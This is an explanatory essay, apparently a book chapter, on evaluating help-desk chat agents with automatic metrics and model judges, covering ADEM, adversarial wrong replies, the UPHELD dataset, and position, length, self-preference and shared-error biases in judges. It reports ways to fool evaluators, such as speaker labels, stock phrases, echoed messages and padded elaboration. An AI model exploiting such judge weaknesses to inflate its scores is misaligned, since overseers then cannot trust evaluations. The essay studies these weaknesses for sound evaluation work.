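Liu and colleagues suggested training an evaluator on human ratings, and several of them then built one, called ADEM. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, collected 4,104 ratings of replies to Twitter messages. The replies came from three programs and from people. On 616 replies reserved for testing, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 with human ratings, compared with 0.12 for BLEU-2. Across the four sources, ADEM's correlation was 0.954.

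The correlation of 0.44 was real progress, especially since each reply had only one human rating, which limits how high the correlation can go. The 0.954 is much weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only four points, one of which is for human writers. With so few points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to nearly 1.

Lowe and colleagues also trained ADEM without the replies from one source and then tested it on that source alone, which is how a team would use it to score a new agent. The correlation with human ratings averaged 0.13 and was 0.03 for the worst source. Some of the drop must come from the narrower range of quality within one source, which lowers any correlation. They concluded that ADEM could generalise to three of the four sources, which seems generous for correlations of 0.15 to 0.20.

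Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, tried to make ADEM give wrong scores by altering Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average.

| Reply | ADEM's average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 |
| Original with its words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| Original with its words jumbled | 2.73 |
| A repeat of the conversation so far | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?", whatever the conversation | 3.18 |

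The main problem is that ADEM gives reversed sentences the same average score as good replies, so it isn't measuring whether a reply makes sense. The low score for the originals matters less. ADEM's developers had already noticed that it avoided extreme scores, because its training penalised large errors heavily, and a metric that uses a narrow range can still rank replies correctly.

Both results can be true because the 616 test replies came from people and from programs that mostly produced readable English. A correlation applies only to the kinds of reply in the sample, and this sample contained no reversed sentences.

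### Wrong replies that share the right words

Many later metrics were trained with random messages from other conversations as examples of bad replies. These messages are usually off topic, so a metric can reject them by topic alone. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020), Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues asked people to write wrong replies that were harder to reject. Their dataset, DailyDialog++, has five such replies for each of 11,429 conversations, all reusing or echoing words from the conversation. For instance, when one speaker says that doing push-ups is a piece of cake, a wrong reply offers a piece of cake before the gym.

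The researchers also trained a metric, DEB, on 727 million Reddit conversations. It distinguished relevant replies from random ones 88% of the time, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.52 for individual replies and 0.70 across agents. Its performance dropped substantially on the specially written wrong replies. This drop is a concern for a help desk, whose agents rarely talk about something unrelated and are more likely to answer a question about returning a kettle with a fluent paragraph about the kettle's warranty.

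*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 metrics on ten datasets and found that metrics that did well on the data their developers had used often did worse on other data. A correlation from a published paper is therefore weak evidence of how well a metric will do on the shop's messages.

### Correlation and resistance to manipulation

Model judges are much harder to fool than ADEM, but they also have weaknesses. In *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025) tested judges built on four language models, along with UniEval, a smaller trained metric. They measured how well each evaluator's scores correlated with human ratings and how often the evaluator scored a manipulated reply at least as high as the corresponding good reply.

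The manipulated replies fell into four groups. Some began with a speaker label such as "teacher:", a trick that had raised an agent's score in an earlier competition. Others were stock phrases like "I don't know, what do you think?", damaged versions of the good reply, or repeats of the previous message. The table shows results for six of the nine evaluators on everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset.

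| Evaluator | Correlation with people (τ) | Speaker label | Stock phrase | Damaged reply | Repeated message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.56 | 27% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.53 | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| Mixtral, direct | 0.51 | 32% | 6% | 10% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 0.51 | 11% | 4% | 6% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.49 | 1% | 4% | 3% | 39% |
| UniEval | 0.35 | 7% | 6% | 3% | 76% |

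Anyone choosing by correlation would have picked direct scoring with GPT-4o, which failed on speaker labels 27% of the time. Weighted scoring with the same model failed only 3% of the time. On DailyDialog, weighting slightly lowered the correlation for all four language models but made them harder to fool.

Much of the difference is due to ties. If a judge gives both the good reply and its labelled copy a 4, the benchmark counts that as a failure, though the judge hasn't preferred the worse reply. Whether a judge should mark a reply down for a stray "agent:" is also debatable. The results for repeated messages are more worrying, since an agent that only echoes the customer is plainly useless.

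Vasselli and colleagues conclude that correlation with human ratings and robustness don't always go together. But across all nine evaluators on DailyDialog, those with higher correlations tended to be harder to fool (the correlation between τ and the average failure rate is about −0.56, though nine related evaluators are too few to estimate it precisely). Correlation is useful for an initial selection of evaluators, but it doesn't show which faults an evaluator misses.

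UniEval's developers trained it on material derived from another dataset, Topical-Chat. Repeated messages caused it to err only 4% of the time on Topical-Chat conversations, compared with 76% on DailyDialog. The researchers think longer replies made the task easier on Topical-Chat, but this could also be another case of a metric working best on data similar to its training data. The judges in this test are old, and newer ones would probably do better on such crude manipulations. The test didn't include the shop's more serious faults, such as misstating the returns policy.

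### UPHELD

The largest recent test on ordinary conversations gave much less favourable results for model judges. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, from the freelance marketplace Upwork, introduced a dataset called UPHELD at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The company hired professional script writers, with backgrounds ranging from novels to education, to write conversations between a user and an assistant in scenarios such as cancelling a subscription, choosing a university course and following a recipe. Proofreaders and other writers then checked the scripts.

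At each turn, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far, without the writer's next line, and had it write its own. They used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and included a paraphrase of the writer's line and a random reply as checks. An annotator saw the conversation, the writer's line and the new reply, without knowing where either came from. The annotator then rated whether both contained the same information (1 to 5), whether the same person could have said both (three levels), and whether the new reply was a reasonable way to continue (yes or no).

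Five annotators judged each reply, giving 153,578 labels in all. (The paper gives the number of conversations as 800 in one place and 53 in another.) Average agreement was modest (κ = 0.33), and all five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the items.

The researchers then compared twelve evaluators with these labels. They also trained ensembles on the human labels to combine the twelve scores into one. To see whether the results held on other datasets, they had people label replies from Chatbot Arena and Topical-Chat in the same way.

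| Evaluator | Same content, UPHELD | Same content, Arena | Same content, Topical-Chat | Same style, UPHELD | Reasonable, UPHELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| BERTScore (matches words by embedding) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Embedding of the whole message | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
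| Judge, yes or no with explanation | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Judge, 1 to 5 with explanation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Ensemble, linear regression | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Ensemble, support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble, random forest | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

On content, three other versions of ROUGE scored between 0.24 and 0.32, and two other versions of BERTScore 0.36 and 0.40.

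The random forest, which combines many decision trees, did best on all three questions on UPHELD. On the Arena replies, its correlation fell to 0.23 for content, below every individual evaluator in the table, and to 0.04 for style. It had apparently learned peculiarities of UPHELD. Linear regression, which only adds up weighted scores, largely kept its correlation for content.

The paper reports that ensembles improve on the best single metric by 30–40%, but its own table shows a gain of about 9% on content (from 0.58 to 0.63) and nearly 50% on style.

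### What the UPHELD labels reward

The researchers conclude that model judges are weak evaluators of conversations like these. Their evidence is much weaker than one would expect from 153,578 labels, mainly because two of the three questions are about how closely a reply resembles one human-written line, which is exactly what similarity metrics measure.

In one conversation, a customer asked for a personal trainer who was free on Thursdays. In the writer's version, the assistant named two, Allie and Marcelo. The model, which had no list of trainers, offered to help and asked where the customer was. The annotator gave the model's reply 2 out of 5 for content but called it reasonable. If these labels were the standard, an automatic judge that approved of the reply would be counted as wrong.

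The instructions also capped the content score at 3 for a reply that included everything in the writer's line but was wordier or more detailed. This may be why GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4o, a newer and generally stronger model whose replies the researchers found wordier. After the researchers trained an older Llama model on other UPHELD conversations, it roughly matched GPT-5. Training on the same writers' scripts should help a model write like them, but it's less clear that it makes the model a better assistant.

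The researchers anticipated the objection that many different replies can be good. They had GPT-4o continue 100 UPHELD conversations twice, and it judged the two continuations similar in content 93% of the time, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. This shows that one model's replies tend to be similar to each other, but it doesn't show that any good reply would resemble the writer's. The annotators' labels suggest that it need not, because annotators called more than 80% of every real model's replies reasonable but often gave low marks for content similarity.

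Asking whether a reply is reasonable comes closest to the help desk's "acceptable". Every evaluator failed on this question, with correlations of 0.17 or less. But when nearly all replies are reasonable, there is little variation for a score to correlate with. The researchers treat these labels as little more than a sanity check.

The judges' prompts also put them at a disadvantage. The yes-or-no judge had to decide whether two replies contained the same information, while the version that also explained its answer had to decide whether a reply seemed natural and human. Because the two versions answered different questions, the drop from 0.40 to 0.23 can't be attributed to the explanation. None of the published judge prompts asked about style. However, giving the judges the annotators' own instructions, which did ask about style, made the results slightly worse.

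The table also mixes correlation coefficients that aren't comparable. The researchers used Pearson's correlation for numerical scores, its point-biserial version for yes-or-no scores, and Cramér's V for categories. The correlation between a yes-or-no score and a five-point rating can't reach 1. If the five ratings are equally common and a judge answers "yes" to exactly the replies that people rated 4 or 5, the correlation is only 0.87.

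Cramér's V is stricter still because it ignores how close two ratings are. Suppose a judge matches the human rating half the time and is otherwise one point too high or one point too low, equally often, with ratings capped at 1 and 5. Its Pearson correlation is 0.90 and its Cramér's V is 0.59. If the researchers treated the judges' 1-to-5 ratings as categories, the correlation could be respectable despite figures like 0.26.

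### Where people agree

The yes-or-no judge did much better on replies where the annotators agreed with each other. It matched their most common answer 76% of the time when two of the five had given that answer, 80% when three or four had, and 93% when all five had. Its correlation with the content ratings was 0.33 on all replies and 0.83 on those where the annotators were unanimous.

The rise is again partly due to spread. Annotators agreed most about the random replies and the paraphrases, which lie at opposite ends of the scale, so every evaluator improved on the unanimous cases. But the order of the evaluators also changed. On unanimous cases, the judge scored 0.83, higher than ROUGE-L (0.68) and BERTScore (0.65), though both still scored higher than the judge on style. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that judges are weaker than word overlap.

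In studies where people and the judge answered the same question, such as those on HealthBench and SIM-VAIL, judges agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other. So UPHELD is better evidence that a judge can't guess what a particular writer would have said than that it can't recognise a good reply.

For the help desk, a model judge with the returns policy in its prompt is the most sensible choice. A reference-based metric would be reasonable only for replies with nearly fixed wording, such as the shop's address. The manager should validate the judge on real replies from A and B, leaving out any random or absurd ones, which would inflate the result. She could have two careful annotators label 300 replies and compare the judge's κ with each of them to their κ with each other. She should also give the judge the same planted faults as the annotators, since agreement won't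 reveal errors that all of them miss, and report its results for A and B separately. If the judge accepts B's bad replies more often than A's, a good average κ can hide an error that reverses the comparison. (Later sections cover tests for particular biases and the correction of scores.)

### Simulated customers

In UPHELD's method, a model supplies only the next line of a finished script. This requires no customers, but the agent's replies never affect the rest of the conversation. If B loses track of an answer and asks for the order number twice, the method won't show it, because the script always continues from a human writer's lines. A user simulator plays the customer for the whole conversation, writing the complaint and answering the agent's questions, so a new version of A can have a thousand conversations in an afternoon.

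Simulators are also useful when testing would put real users at risk. SIM-VAIL, for example, has a model play vulnerable people. The shop would need to check whether an agent that does better with simulated customers also does better with real ones.

The 2022 experiment by Smith's team gives some evidence on simulated users, because an agent chatting with itself is a crude simulation of a chat with a person. Self-chats and chats with people produced the same winner in all three comparisons, and the gaps had the same order of size. But the researchers had picked variants they expected to lose, so the result may not apply to two close competitors. It also may not apply when a separate model plays the customer, because in a self-chat a bad agent also gets a bad partner.

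Many studies, including *Useless but Safe?*, check whether the simulated messages look human, which is an easier test. Even with perfectly natural messages, the evaluation can be wrong if the simulated customers know or want different things from real customers.

Suppose a quarter of the shop's customers don't have their order number. Both agents give acceptable replies 80% of the time to customers who have it. For the others, A succeeds 40% of the time and B 20%, which produces the overall rates of 70% and 65%. If a simulator always supplied the order number when asked, both agents would succeed 80% of the time, and no evaluator, human or automatic, could detect the difference between A and B from those conversations.

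The most direct check is to run both agents with real and simulated customers and compare A's lead in each, but this takes a lot of data. With 500 real and 500 simulated rated conversations per agent, the difference between the two leads has a standard deviation of about 4 points, nearly as large as the lead itself. It's easier to compare how the customers behave. The manager can take a few hundred real conversations and count how many people lack an order number, send a one-word answer, change the subject or give up. If 25% of real customers lack the number and 2% of simulated ones do, she can rewrite the simulator's instructions before running either agent.

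## Testing a model judge for systematic bias

The manager has now chosen a model judge and compared its verdicts with people's on replies from both agents. If the judge's remaining mistakes are random, they mostly cancel out over many replies. But some may follow a pattern, for example if the judge favours long replies and agent A writes longer ones than agent B. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this error, and neither does checking the judge against annotators who have the same preference. The manager can find it by changing one feature of the replies or the prompt, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing whether the verdicts change.

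### Position

When a model judge compares two replies, one has to come first in the prompt. Swapping them doesn't change the question, but it changes the text the model receives and may change its verdict. Researchers know much more about the size of this effect than about its cause.

Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good replies 60% of the time. If A always comes first, A wins 60% of comparisons without being any better. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, A wins 60% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, so its average is 50%, as it should be. If the two verdicts on each pair are independent, they combine like this:

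| | Picks A when A is second | Picks B when A is second |
|---|---|---|
| **Picks A when A is first** | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| **Picks B when A is first** | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% |

The judge picks the first reply both times in 36% of pairs and the second reply both times in 16%, so its verdicts conflict in 52% of pairs. The imbalance between the two kinds of conflict is the evidence of bias. The 52% total is not, because a judge that tossed a fair coin would contradict itself in 50% of pairs.

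When a real judge sees the same pair in both orders, its two verdicts are rarely independent. Suppose a judge has a firm opinion on 80% of pairs, split evenly between the agents, and picks whichever reply comes first in the other 20%. It would choose the first reply 60% of the time but contradict itself in only 20% of pairs.

A judge's verdicts can conflict even when the order stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges sometimes changed their verdict on an identical prompt, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make output repeatable. The manager should therefore run some pairs twice in the same order as a control. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) did this with pairs of statements from political science. The model picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated requests, but swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another,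 so most of those changes were due to order. In one study the model favoured the second statement. In the other, changes towards the first and second statements nearly cancelled out, which shows that a judge can have almost no average position bias and still give unstable verdicts.

Position bias varies widely between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, presenting the answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often (a gap of 0.002 from one half), while Qwen 3 8B was 0.192 from one half, which means it chose one position 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 0.125 from one half.

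Position bias also varies between tests of the same judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) used summaries of news articles and found 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depended on order. It picked whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first for only one. But *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no position preference in the same model when it compared answers to factual questions. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position in both studies, whereas in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) the first reply won the majority on 21 of 29 questions. A count like that shows bias only if each reply appears first equally often, since the first replies might otherwise be better. A published figure for a judge therefore can't replace a test on the shop's own replies.

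The usual remedy for position bias is to run both orders and either average the verdicts or count a conflict as a tie. This doubles the number of verdicts needed. Putting A first in a random half of the pairs removes the average advantage with only one verdict per pair, but it doesn't show which verdicts depend on the order. Swapping the order also doesn't improve the judge's ability to compare answers. As *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out, if the two verdicts on a pair conflict, one is right and the other wrong, so the judge's average accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50%.

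### What averaging the two orders leaves behind

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging over both orders can also shrink the measured gap between two systems. Suppose A's replies are a little better, so that a judge with no position bias would pick A 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1). Another judge responds to quality in the same way but picks the first of two equal replies 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1). In the study's model, the odds multiply. With A first, the odds for A are 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, or 93%. With A second, they are 1.5 ÷ 9 = 0.17, or 14%. The average is 54%, so A still wins, but by a much smaller margin than with the unbiased judge.

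Let D be the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equally good replies, minus the rate at which it picks the second. For replies of similar quality, averaging the two orders multiplies the judge's apparent responsiveness to quality by about 1 − D². A judge that picks the first reply 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so the factor is 0.36. At 60%, D is 0.2 and the factor is 0.96, so the effect is small.

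OSCAR, the method the researchers propose, keeps the order of each comparison in the data and estimates the position effect along with everything else:

$$\Pr(\text{first reply wins}) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(s_1 - s_2) + \beta_{\text{position}} + \beta_{\text{length}}L + \beta_{\text{family}}F\big)$$

Here σ converts log odds into a probability, s₁ and s₂ are the two agents' scores, and γ is how strongly the judge responds to quality. L compares the lengths of the replies, and F indicates whether one of them comes from the judge's own model family. Each judge has its own γ and its own β for each bias.

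Liu and colleagues applied this method to 65,208 existing verdicts from four datasets. Adding the position term reduced the error in predicting verdicts on new questions by 14–23%, while the length and family terms added little. In a test with 15 judges, the shrinkage was very close to 1 − D². On MT-Bench, the adjustment moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place, which matched the ranking from 1,689 human votes.

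The adjustment changed the leader but brought little practical gain. Only six models had human votes to compare with, the top two were the only ones that changed places, and the error in predicting the human votes fell by just 1.5%. The adjustment also can't correct a judge that ignores quality. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first reply in more than 99% of swapped comparisons, and the researchers had to leave it out of the 15-judge test because its estimated responsiveness was zero even after the adjustment.

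If a single judge sees every pair in both orders, a position effect of this kind can't change which of the help desk's agents is ahead. The manager needs a model like OSCAR if she wants to know how large A's lead is, or if she combines several judges and gives more weight to the responsive ones.

### Length and formatting

Longer replies often contain more information, so a judge may mistake signs of thoroughness for the real thing. Xu's team tested this with pairs of replies that were equal in content. GPT-4o-mini picked the version with authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration in every pair, and did the same for the version with Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and the like). It marked down obvious filler, so the researchers concluded that it favours apparent substance rather than length itself.

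That test requires replies written for the purpose. A cheaper approach is to look for a link between length and verdicts in ordinary comparisons, and then subtract it. *Reliability without Validity*, for example, measures length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. Xu and colleagues prove that no such calculation can separate a bias towards long replies from a real advantage of long replies. Their model resembles OSCAR's, but scores individual replies instead of agents:

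$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

Reply *a* comes first. Its quality is θₐ, and xₐ is 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The length bias is c, and κ is the position effect. Now add any number δ to the quality of every elaborate reply and subtract δ from the bias. When an elaborate reply meets a terse one, its advantage in quality grows by δ, but its advantage from bias shrinks by the same amount:

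$$(\text{quality gap} + \delta) + (\text{bias} - \delta) = \text{quality gap} + \text{bias}$$

If δ is added to the quality of every elaborate reply and subtracted from the judge's bias toward elaborate replies, the two changes cancel when an elaborate reply is compared with a terse one. Two elaborate replies both gain δ, so the gap between them stays the same, and two terse replies don't change. The model therefore predicts the same result for every comparison, and the results can't separate quality from bias. For example, if an elaborate reply beats a terse one 73% of the time (log odds of 1), it could be better by 1 with no bias, equally good with a bias of 1, or worse by 1 with a bias of 2. The position effect can be separated from quality because the same reply can appear first in one comparison and second in another, while its length never changes.

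More data doesn't help either. The researchers took 48 sets of replies, changed the value of c, and refitted the qualities. The fit didn't worsen to four decimal places, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

Statistical software will still report a value for c, because it adds starting assumptions (a prior) to the data. With the priors in this study, the estimate is

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\lambda N\,\text{Cov}(\phi, x)}{\lambda N\,\text{Var}(x) + 1/\tau^2}$$

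where φ = θ + cx is how good a reply appears to the judge, N is the number of replies, and λ and τ set the strength of the priors. The formula blames bias for whatever association exists between length and apparent quality. It is right only if long replies are no better than short ones on average.

Correcting a judge for length bias can make it less accurate, because longer replies are sometimes better. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction started to do harm once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. If agent A's replies are longer than agent B's because they include the returns address, the correction would penalise A for being helpful.

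### Extra data that separate length from quality

One solution is to write the same content at two lengths. Both versions then have the same quality θ, which cancels when the judge compares them, leaving only the length bias and the position effect. With 40 pieces of content in two versions each, moving c by up to one unit from its best value lowered the log-likelihood (the standard measure of fit) by as much as 172.7, compared with zero when the analysis treated every version as a separate reply. The manager could do this with 40 replies from A and B, but somebody must check that the two versions of each reply are equally useful, and the result applies only to the kind of elaboration she added.

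The other way is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. Xu and colleagues tried this on 60 sets of replies. With 40 labels, the rule applied the correction 59% of the time when length was misleading and never when length was a real sign of quality. With 60 sets, the true rate of harmful corrections could still be as high as 6%. On one subset of LLMBar, whose pairs often have a worse answer that looks more impressive, a correction fitted to human labels raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. The approach depends on labels from people who don't share the judge's bias toward long replies.

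### Cheap judges and frontier judges

For their main experiment, the researchers built answers out of true and false statements, so they knew each answer's quality, and made some answers wordier regardless of quality. Each set had 30 answers, five of them fully correct. For each of fifteen judges, they measured the share of the fully correct answers that the judge put in its top five, with and without the length correction. The table shows results for nine of the judges. A positive position term means the judge favours the first reply.

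| Judge | Length term (c) | Position term (κ) | Top five found, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.78 | 0.35 | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.32 | −1.30 | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1.00 | −2.40 | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | −0.84 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 93% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1.42 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.22 | −0.31 | 100% | 100% |
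| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 | 1.36 | 100% | 100% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that length bias is strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones. The evidence is convincing for most of the cheap judges, although Claude Haiku slightly preferred terse answers. The conclusion about frontier judges is less certain because each was tested on only one to three sets of answers. A length term of 0.46 would make Claude Sonnet pick the wordier of two otherwise equal replies about 61% of the time, yet it found all five correct answers because they were clearly better than the rest. Comparing two agents as close as A and B would be a harder test.

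The table also shows that even a strong judge needs the two-order test. By these estimates, GPT-5.1 would pick the first of two equal answers 72% of the time and Claude Opus 80%. Showing both orders does not reduce length bias, however. A majority vote over swapped orders left the five cheap judges with the strongest length bias at 61% of the top five, the same as before.

A small shop's simplest remedy for length bias is probably a better judge model. At July 2026 prices, GPT-4o-mini with the correction and a careful choice of comparisons found 89% of the top five for about 1.4 cents per set, while GPT-5.1 found all of them for about 42 cents. The researchers rightly stress the price ratio, which matters to anyone ranking millions of replies, but the shop's manager would hardly notice the difference.

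### Preference for the judge's own model

A judge may favour agent A's responses if both use the same underlying model. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models could recognise their own summaries of news articles and tended to favour them, and that the two were correlated. Another proposed explanation is that a judge rates text highly when the wording is predictable to it.

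*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested recognition and familiarity as explanations for self-preference, using a ratio that equals 1 when a judge treats its own output like everyone else's. Among the outputs most predictable to the judges, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming problems, but only 1.03 on medical conversations. On the programming problems, it reached 1.88 for outputs the judge identified as its own. These results fit recognition better than familiarity, but recognised outputs may also differ in other ways.

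A judge may prefer its own replies because they are better. If it picks them over another model's 70% of the time, and they really are better 70% of the time, it has no bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts an independent "gold" rating of the judge's replies from the judge's own rating of them, so that only undeserved credit counts as bias.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when a judge gives its own wrong answer undeserved credit, the cause may not be self-preference. A model usually gets a question wrong because it finds the question hard, and so it also finds it hard to judge other answers to that question. To test whether authorship matters, the researchers replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one 40%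 of the time, and the other model's wrong answer 35% of the time, only the 5-point difference can be self-preference.

They reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons. Some of the results:

| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, exam questions (MMLU) | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
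| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The percentage is high partly because the original measure is crude. A judge that chose at random would pick its own worse answer half the time and look badly biased. The remaining bias still matters, since 19 or 23 points could easily decide a comparison between close agents. If the substitute answer comes from a related model, the control may also remove a preference for the judge's whole model family.

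*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality, though individual judges varied a lot. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap between its scores for its own selections and for others', but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi K2.6's selections among the best.

The manager can avoid the question by choosing a judge from a family that neither agent uses. If A and B come from two families and all her judges come from the same two, comparisons may never settle it. Suppose a judge from each family splits its verdicts evenly between A and B. The agents could be equally good and the judges fair, or A could be better and both judges biased towards B. Liu and colleagues prove that such explanations can fit the data equally well, and that adding a judge from a third family can distinguish between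 them.

### Errors shared between judge and agent

A judge model unrelated to the agent can still make the same mistakes. For example, if both default to a 14-day return period, the judge will accept a reply that gives 14 days even when the shop in question allows 30.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this matters with 8,707 exam questions. 39 models answered the questions as multiple choice, which showed how accurate each model was and which wrong options it chose. The models then answered the same questions in their own words, and nine judges marked these answers without an answer key.

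The researchers measured the similarity between a judge and a model with a formula like the one for Cohen's κ:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected from their accuracies}}{1 - \text{agreement expected from their accuracies}}$$

The measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, and it counts two models as agreeing on an error only if they favour the same wrong option.

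Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since a weak model will resemble a good judge less. With accuracy held constant, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

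Using a judge from another company is therefore only a partial remedy. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get more capable, which would make it harder to find a judge that makes different mistakes. The help desk would do better to give the judge facts to check replies against. The judges in this study had only their own knowledge, and a judge with the returns policy in its prompt has to guess less. The manager already has separate results for A and B from validating the judge, and these show whether it still accepts one agent's bad replies more often.

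### The wording of the prompt

A judge's prompt has to define a good reply, and small differences in that definition can change the verdicts. Defining it as "complete, detailed help" can lead the judge to favor longer replies. If the prompt only requires an acceptable reply, the judge has no rule for whether a reply that asks for an order number qualifies.

A model judge's ratings can depend on the order of the items in its marking scheme, which shouldn't matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed order with a balanced one. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least bias on average, put a different response first for 21–38% of prompts, depending on the dataset. Many of those responses may have been close in quality, but the result shows that switching from comparisons to absolute ratings doesn't eliminate order effects.

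To test for this, the manager can write five versions of the prompt that mean the same thing, with the criteria in different orders, and run all of them on the same replies from A and B. If A leads by 4 to 6 points under every version, the wording hardly matters. If the lead ranges from −2 to 8, she should average the lead over the versions and report the range.

A researcher shouldn't choose a judge prompt only because it agrees best with her annotators, since part of its score may be luck. If 20 prompts each had a true agreement of 80% and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 84% on 300 labelled replies by chance. She can choose a prompt using one set of labels and measure its accuracy on another.

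### Panels of several judges

If one judge has biases, it seems natural to ask several and take a vote. Voting works well when the judges make different mistakes, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether they do. Nine models from seven families classified pairs of sentences, for instance by whether one follows from the other. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth depends on its size, k, and the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ:

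$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

At that correlation, even an infinitely large panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.391). On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent voting would have given about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

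A panel is still a reasonable precaution against picking a bad judge when there are no labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main dataset, 4.5 points below the panel, and Kohli knew which judge was best only because the labels were available. If the manager has labels, she can find the best judge herself. She should use her own replies to do it, because a judge's rank can change with the benchmark. In *Reliability without Validity*, 11 of the 21 judges moved by four or more places in the ranking from one benchmark to another.

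The sentence tasks may exaggerate the problem, since people disagreed moderately or strongly on two-thirds of the items, and the "errors" there may be reasonable minority views. But the correlation was similar when the same panel chose between pairs of responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less overlap among ten other judges on preference pairs. Their average correlation was 0.206, so together they provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Their 1,000 verdicts on 100 pairs are therefore equivalent to about 350 independent ones, and treating them as 1,000 will lead researchers to report differences that don't exist. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training didn't eliminate the shared errors.

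A panel also reduces some biases more than others. Of the fifteen judges that Xu's team tested, ten favoured the first position and five the second, so a mixed panel would cancel some of its position bias. Thirteen of the fifteen favoured elaborate answers, so a panel vote would mostly preserve that preference.

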